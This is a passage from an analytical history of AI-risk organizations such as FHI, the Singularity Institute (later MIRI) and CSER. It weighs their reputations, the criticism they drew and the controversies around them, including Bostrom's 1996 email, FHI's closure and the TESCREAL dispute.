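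### University names in the press

Bostrom saw an advantage in having one platform inside a university and one outside. The academic one made it easier to attract postdoctoral researchers and "to get the ear of policy-makers and media". The Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds and run grass-roots projects such as LessWrong. Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's director, quoted these remarks with approval in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* and agreed that FHI's place at Oxford gave the whole subject credibility.

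Two BBC News reports illustrate the effect. In November 2012, *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* covered the new Cambridge centre's plans to study dangerous AI, which the Singularity Institute had been warning about for years. In April 2013, *How are humans going to become extinct?* reported on FHI and quoted Daniel Dewey on an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky had long written about. The article introduced Dewey as an expert on machine superintelligence who had worked at Google. He had also been a research associate of the Singularity Institute.

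A university's name got the subject reported, but it didn't guarantee a sober headline. The name wasn't the only difference, since a new centre with Martin Rees and a Skype founder behind it is more newsworthy than an existing charity repeating its argument.

### Sotala's count

Kaj Sotala posted his comparison, *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, on 25 September 2011. He ignored fundraising and hiring and counted only output.

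| 2008–2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters, 3 book editions | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 for the articles, 15 for a report on brain emulation | 1 |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted; far fewer |
| Groups or events given policy advice | 23 | – |
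| Income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 in 2008; $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala concluded that FHI's record looked much more impressive overall, though FHI was less focused on AI. He added that Yudkowsky's series of blog posts on rationality, about a million words long, might have had more influence than all the papers from both institutes, though Sotala couldn't measure this.

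The comparison favours FHI somewhat, because FHI had published a report of its achievements, while Sotala had to piece together the Singularity Institute's from a blog. FHI's income is also a rough estimate. A commenter added up £231,000 in donations and doubled it, because FHI's annual report put donations at about half the budget. Both organizations had about three paid staff for part of the period. If the income estimate is right, FHI had only about 13 per cent more money than the Singularity Institute took in during 2009, so money alone doesn't explain the gap in publications.

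Publications don't fully explain the gap in press coverage either. FHI's people appeared in the media about once a week, but apart from one popular paper on cognitive enhancement, its highlighted articles had about one citation each, so citations can't have drawn many journalists. Some called about enhancement, which was a fashionable subject. Oxford's name probably explains much of the rest, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of FHI's greater effort to speak in public.

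### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute appeared on LessWrong in May 2012. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the charity and argued that, given its finances, donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money. Three of his objections were about its ideas:

- Even if the institute designed an AI with goals meant to suit humanity, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Complex plans usually fail without a chance to test and correct them.
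- The institute ignored the safer option of software that only gives advice, the "tool" he had already described to Tallinn.
- Its scenario required a sudden jump to AGI. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He also doubted the organization itself because it had published few papers for its size, its staff seemed to overrate their own rationality, and it had avoided tests that outsiders could score. The 2009 theft amounted to 22 per cent of that year's budget.

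Muehlhauser answered in July. He conceded much of the criticism of the organization and said that two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three people now checked its accounts. He conceded less about the ideas. He argued that advice-giving software could cause harm too, and that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Either way, he said, the world needed specialists who could work out how a piece of mathematics would affect things people value. He also denied that the case for such specialists depended on a sudden jump.

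The reply is more convincing about the need for specialists than about whether this institute had them. Karnofsky could have agreed that specialists were needed and still declined to fund the institute.

Muehlhauser argued that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, because it had already gathered donors, attention and talent. But he admitted that it had also "concentrated some bad reputation which a new organization could launch without". CSER, founded that year, was a new organization, so Tallinn could bring the institute's argument about AI risk to Cambridge without its history of a theft from its funds and a thin publication record.

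### Whether the endorsements were independent

Karnofsky thought that if the institute had argued such an important claim well, it should have had more impressive endorsers. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected they backed the institute for its conference or its ambition. Muehlhauser called the complaint about endorsements "generally true" and said the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them.

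The institute's advisers had even less to do with its work. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled phoning them when he became director. Most were pleased to hear from him and said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. An outsider who took the list of advisers as a sign that eminent people had examined the institute's work would have been misled.

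Real endorsements can mislead too, if the endorsers relied on one another. Suppose an outsider gives the institute's argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound and thinks a capable judge is three times as likely to endorse a sound argument as an unsound one. One endorsement raises the chance to about 43 per cent. A second raises it to about 69 per cent if the second judge assessed the argument independently, but leaves it at 43 per cent if they simply trusted the first.

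Several of the best-known endorsements were linked. Tallinn got the argument from Yudkowsky, and Price took it seriously because of Tallinn. Price and his colleagues then recruited eminent advisers partly to make the subject look respectable. A newspaper reader in 2012 might have counted a Skype founder, a Cambridge philosopher and a list of professors as independent endorsements of the view that AI is dangerous. Rees had reached the subject on his own, so his endorsement was closer to independent, but it concerned catastrophic risk in general.

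When Karnofsky and Tallinn argued in 2011, Tallinn cited praise for Yudkowsky from Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had relevant expertise, but he gave the praise at FHI's conference in Oxford, which was likely to attract people who already took the subject seriously. The institute's staff offered GiveWell weaker evidence when they said that a "friend of the community" had been hired for Google's AGI team. The hiring reflected well on the friend's abilities but had little bearing on the argument.

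Muehlhauser's best example was the leading AI textbook, which discussed Yudkowsky's work and the risks of AI over several pages. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote it, joined CSER's advisory board only later, so that tie, at least, can't explain the coverage. But a textbook can discuss an idea without endorsing the organization behind it.

People in the network also contributed to criticism of the institute. Karnofsky thanked Dario Amodei, Cari Tuna and Nick Beckstead, among others, for comments on a draft of his critique. Beckstead was also working with Muehlhauser on the outline of a paper making the case for AI risk, and he joined FHI a year later. This overlap doesn't undermine the critique, because Karnofsky had no job or grant from the institute to protect and published conclusions that were unwelcome there. Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI are more informative to an outsider than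 continued support from an old friend would have been, because Karnofsky had publicly argued against giving.

### Selling the Singularity name

The Singularity Institute also shared a reputation with Singularity University, which it didn't run, and outsiders could easily confuse the two. Kurzweil, who had sat on the institute's board, was co-founder and chancellor of the university, which taught courses on fast-moving technologies.

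The word "singularity" put some people off. In the LessWrong discussion *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, one commenter reported seeing a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name. This is a single anecdote, but the institute now wanted to reach researchers more than any other audience.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name and use the money to hire mathematicians and computer scientists. Muehlhauser explained that the meaning of the word "singularity" had broadened since 2000. A LessWrong post, *The Singularity Wars*, reported confusion between the two organizations but no quarrel, and praised them for settling the matter with a sale.

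The new name followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it made the change to avoid confusion with the university. In its market research, researchers had also said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI pointed to the plain names of the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study as models. It kept its mission but would now do only research, having handed its rationality training to a separate centre and the Summit to the university.

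The institute was paid to give up a name that had begun to put off the people it hoped to hire. A new name could stop strangers from confusing it with Kurzweil's university, but it didn't improve the institute's reputation among readers who already knew about the theft or disliked the arguments. MIRI's staff still had to publish research that could earn respect on its own merits.

### Bostrom's 1996 email

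In 1996 Bostrom, then a student in London, wrote to the Extropians list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. The thread was about offensive ways of communicating, and he used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear such a statement. He denied disliking black people and warned the list that speaking so bluntly could harm the speaker.

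Bostrom himself republished the message on 9 January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He wanted to disclose it first. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and noted that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He also called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care a moral travesty. On whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, he said that he was no expert and left the question to others. Many critics objected to that last part because it disowned the email without rejecting its central claim.

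Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, reported the university's response to Bostrom's email in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. The university condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible" and said it was investigating. On 13 January the philosophy faculty rejected the views and the language. A black student told the paper that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students.

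The investigation ended in August. In an extract that Bostrom added to his apology page, the investigators say they do not consider him a racist and that they found his apology sincere. The extract omits some text, so it does not give their full reasoning, but it clears him of the most serious charge.

The blame had spread by then. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* named the longtermist movement in its headline. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* described Bostrom as having popularized existential risk. According to *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, Anders Sandberg, his colleague at FHI, had posted the apology on Twitter for him on 11 January. This made the matter look like the institute's as well as its director's. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Linkpost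 Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* raised the concern that the matter might affect how present and future donors saw effective altruist causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's words.

Of the nine organizations in this history's opening table, only the Foresight Institute existed in 1996, so the others could hardly be responsible for the message. It was fair to ask FHI about it, since Bostrom still ran the organization and supervised its staff. The case for blaming organizations that had only listed him as an adviser is much weaker. But they had benefited from his name, and a reader who had given them credit for it would naturally withdraw some of that credit.

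### Why FHI closed

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after the apology. It blamed the philosophy faculty, which it said froze fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Some press coverage linked the closure to the email, and one account said the email had left a stain on the institute's reputation. The freeze on hiring and fundraising began at least two years before the email resurfaced, so the email cannot alone explain the closure. An institute on short contracts that can neither hire nor raise money will shrink regardless of what its director once wrote. But the faculty made its final decision within months of the end of the investigation, and the affair may have made it less willing to rescue FHI, though no public document shows this.

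FHI's account gives one side of a dispute. Oxford said only that it regularly considers how best to organize its research. In his closing report, Sandberg gives the faculty's side some support by conceding that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how others at Oxford would receive its messages. These failings seem to explain the freeze better than anything on the Extropians list does. FHI benefited from Oxford's reputation for nineteen years, but it depended on a faculty that could withdraw that benefit.

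### Epstein and Humanity+

An organization can also be blamed for accepting a donor's money. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that a charity set up by Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, had given $20,000 in 2011 to Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida three years before the gift, so his record was public. It also reported, citing Ben Goertzel's résumé, that Epstein's foundation had paid $100,000 towards Goertzel's salary. Goertzel, then vice chairman of Humanity+, told the newspaper that he didn't want to discuss Epstein and that the reports about him were disturbing and went well beyond what he had known.

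Bostrom and Hughes had left the association's board in January 2010, so the 2011 gift is not evidence that either of them dealt with Epstein. A network diagram linking everyone who ever served on that board would make it look like evidence.

### The TESCREAL dispute

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the broadest attempt to hold the network's members jointly accountable. Torres also co-wrote the history of existential-risk research with Beard. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI to transform the world and want to bring this about safely. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space.

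Gebru and Torres argue that it makes sense to treat these seven movements as one bundle because they grew out of one another and share many of the same people. They trace the bundle through transhumanism to early twentieth-century eugenics, some of whose supporters also hoped to improve the human species. They argue that this inheritance helps explain why wealthy people and companies are trying to build AGI, which its advocates present as a route to utopia. They say the harms fall on people who never chose the project. They would rather engineers built systems with a defined purpose, which others can properly test.

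Hughes had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), he and Eli Sennesh complained that it treats a varied set of movements like a conspiracy and leaves out the left-wing tradition of hoping technology will bring a better future. Hughes, a social democrat who ran IEET for years without adopting Bostrom's priorities, had good reason to feel misdescribed. Ozy Brennan argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree about central questions. Other critics call it guilt by association.

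The charge of guilt by association is fair when the only evidence is a shared name. It would be wrong to attribute Bostrom's 1996 views to Rees because Bostrom once advised CSER, or to assume that someone who gives to malaria charities on effective altruist grounds wants to build AGI. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog but publicly disagreed about the scenario that singularitarians are supposed to believe in.

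But Gebru and Torres also rely on what people wrote, and the charge has less force there. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures" among its dangers, the worry that less intelligent people might have more children and lower the abilities of the species. Bostrom thought genetic engineering would arrive too soon for this to matter, and in his apology he said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. Still, a critic who cites a passage from a founding paper is relying on more than who sat on which board. It is harder to connect that passage to the motives of AI companies two decades later, because their founders also had commercial and scientific reasons to build AGI.

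Recent writers differ in how much of the network's reputation they accept. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker treats rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as parts of one worldview that suits technology billionaires, and he attacks the science behind its hopes for superintelligence and life in space. Ough's chapter on FHI, *The Misfit Prodigy*, is more favorable. It draws on accounts from people who worked there, including Sandberg, who told Ough that Bostrom is at his best when explaining why some question is the most important thing in the universe. Colleagues are well placed to describe how FHI worked, but their praise of its founder is also an endorsement from within the network.
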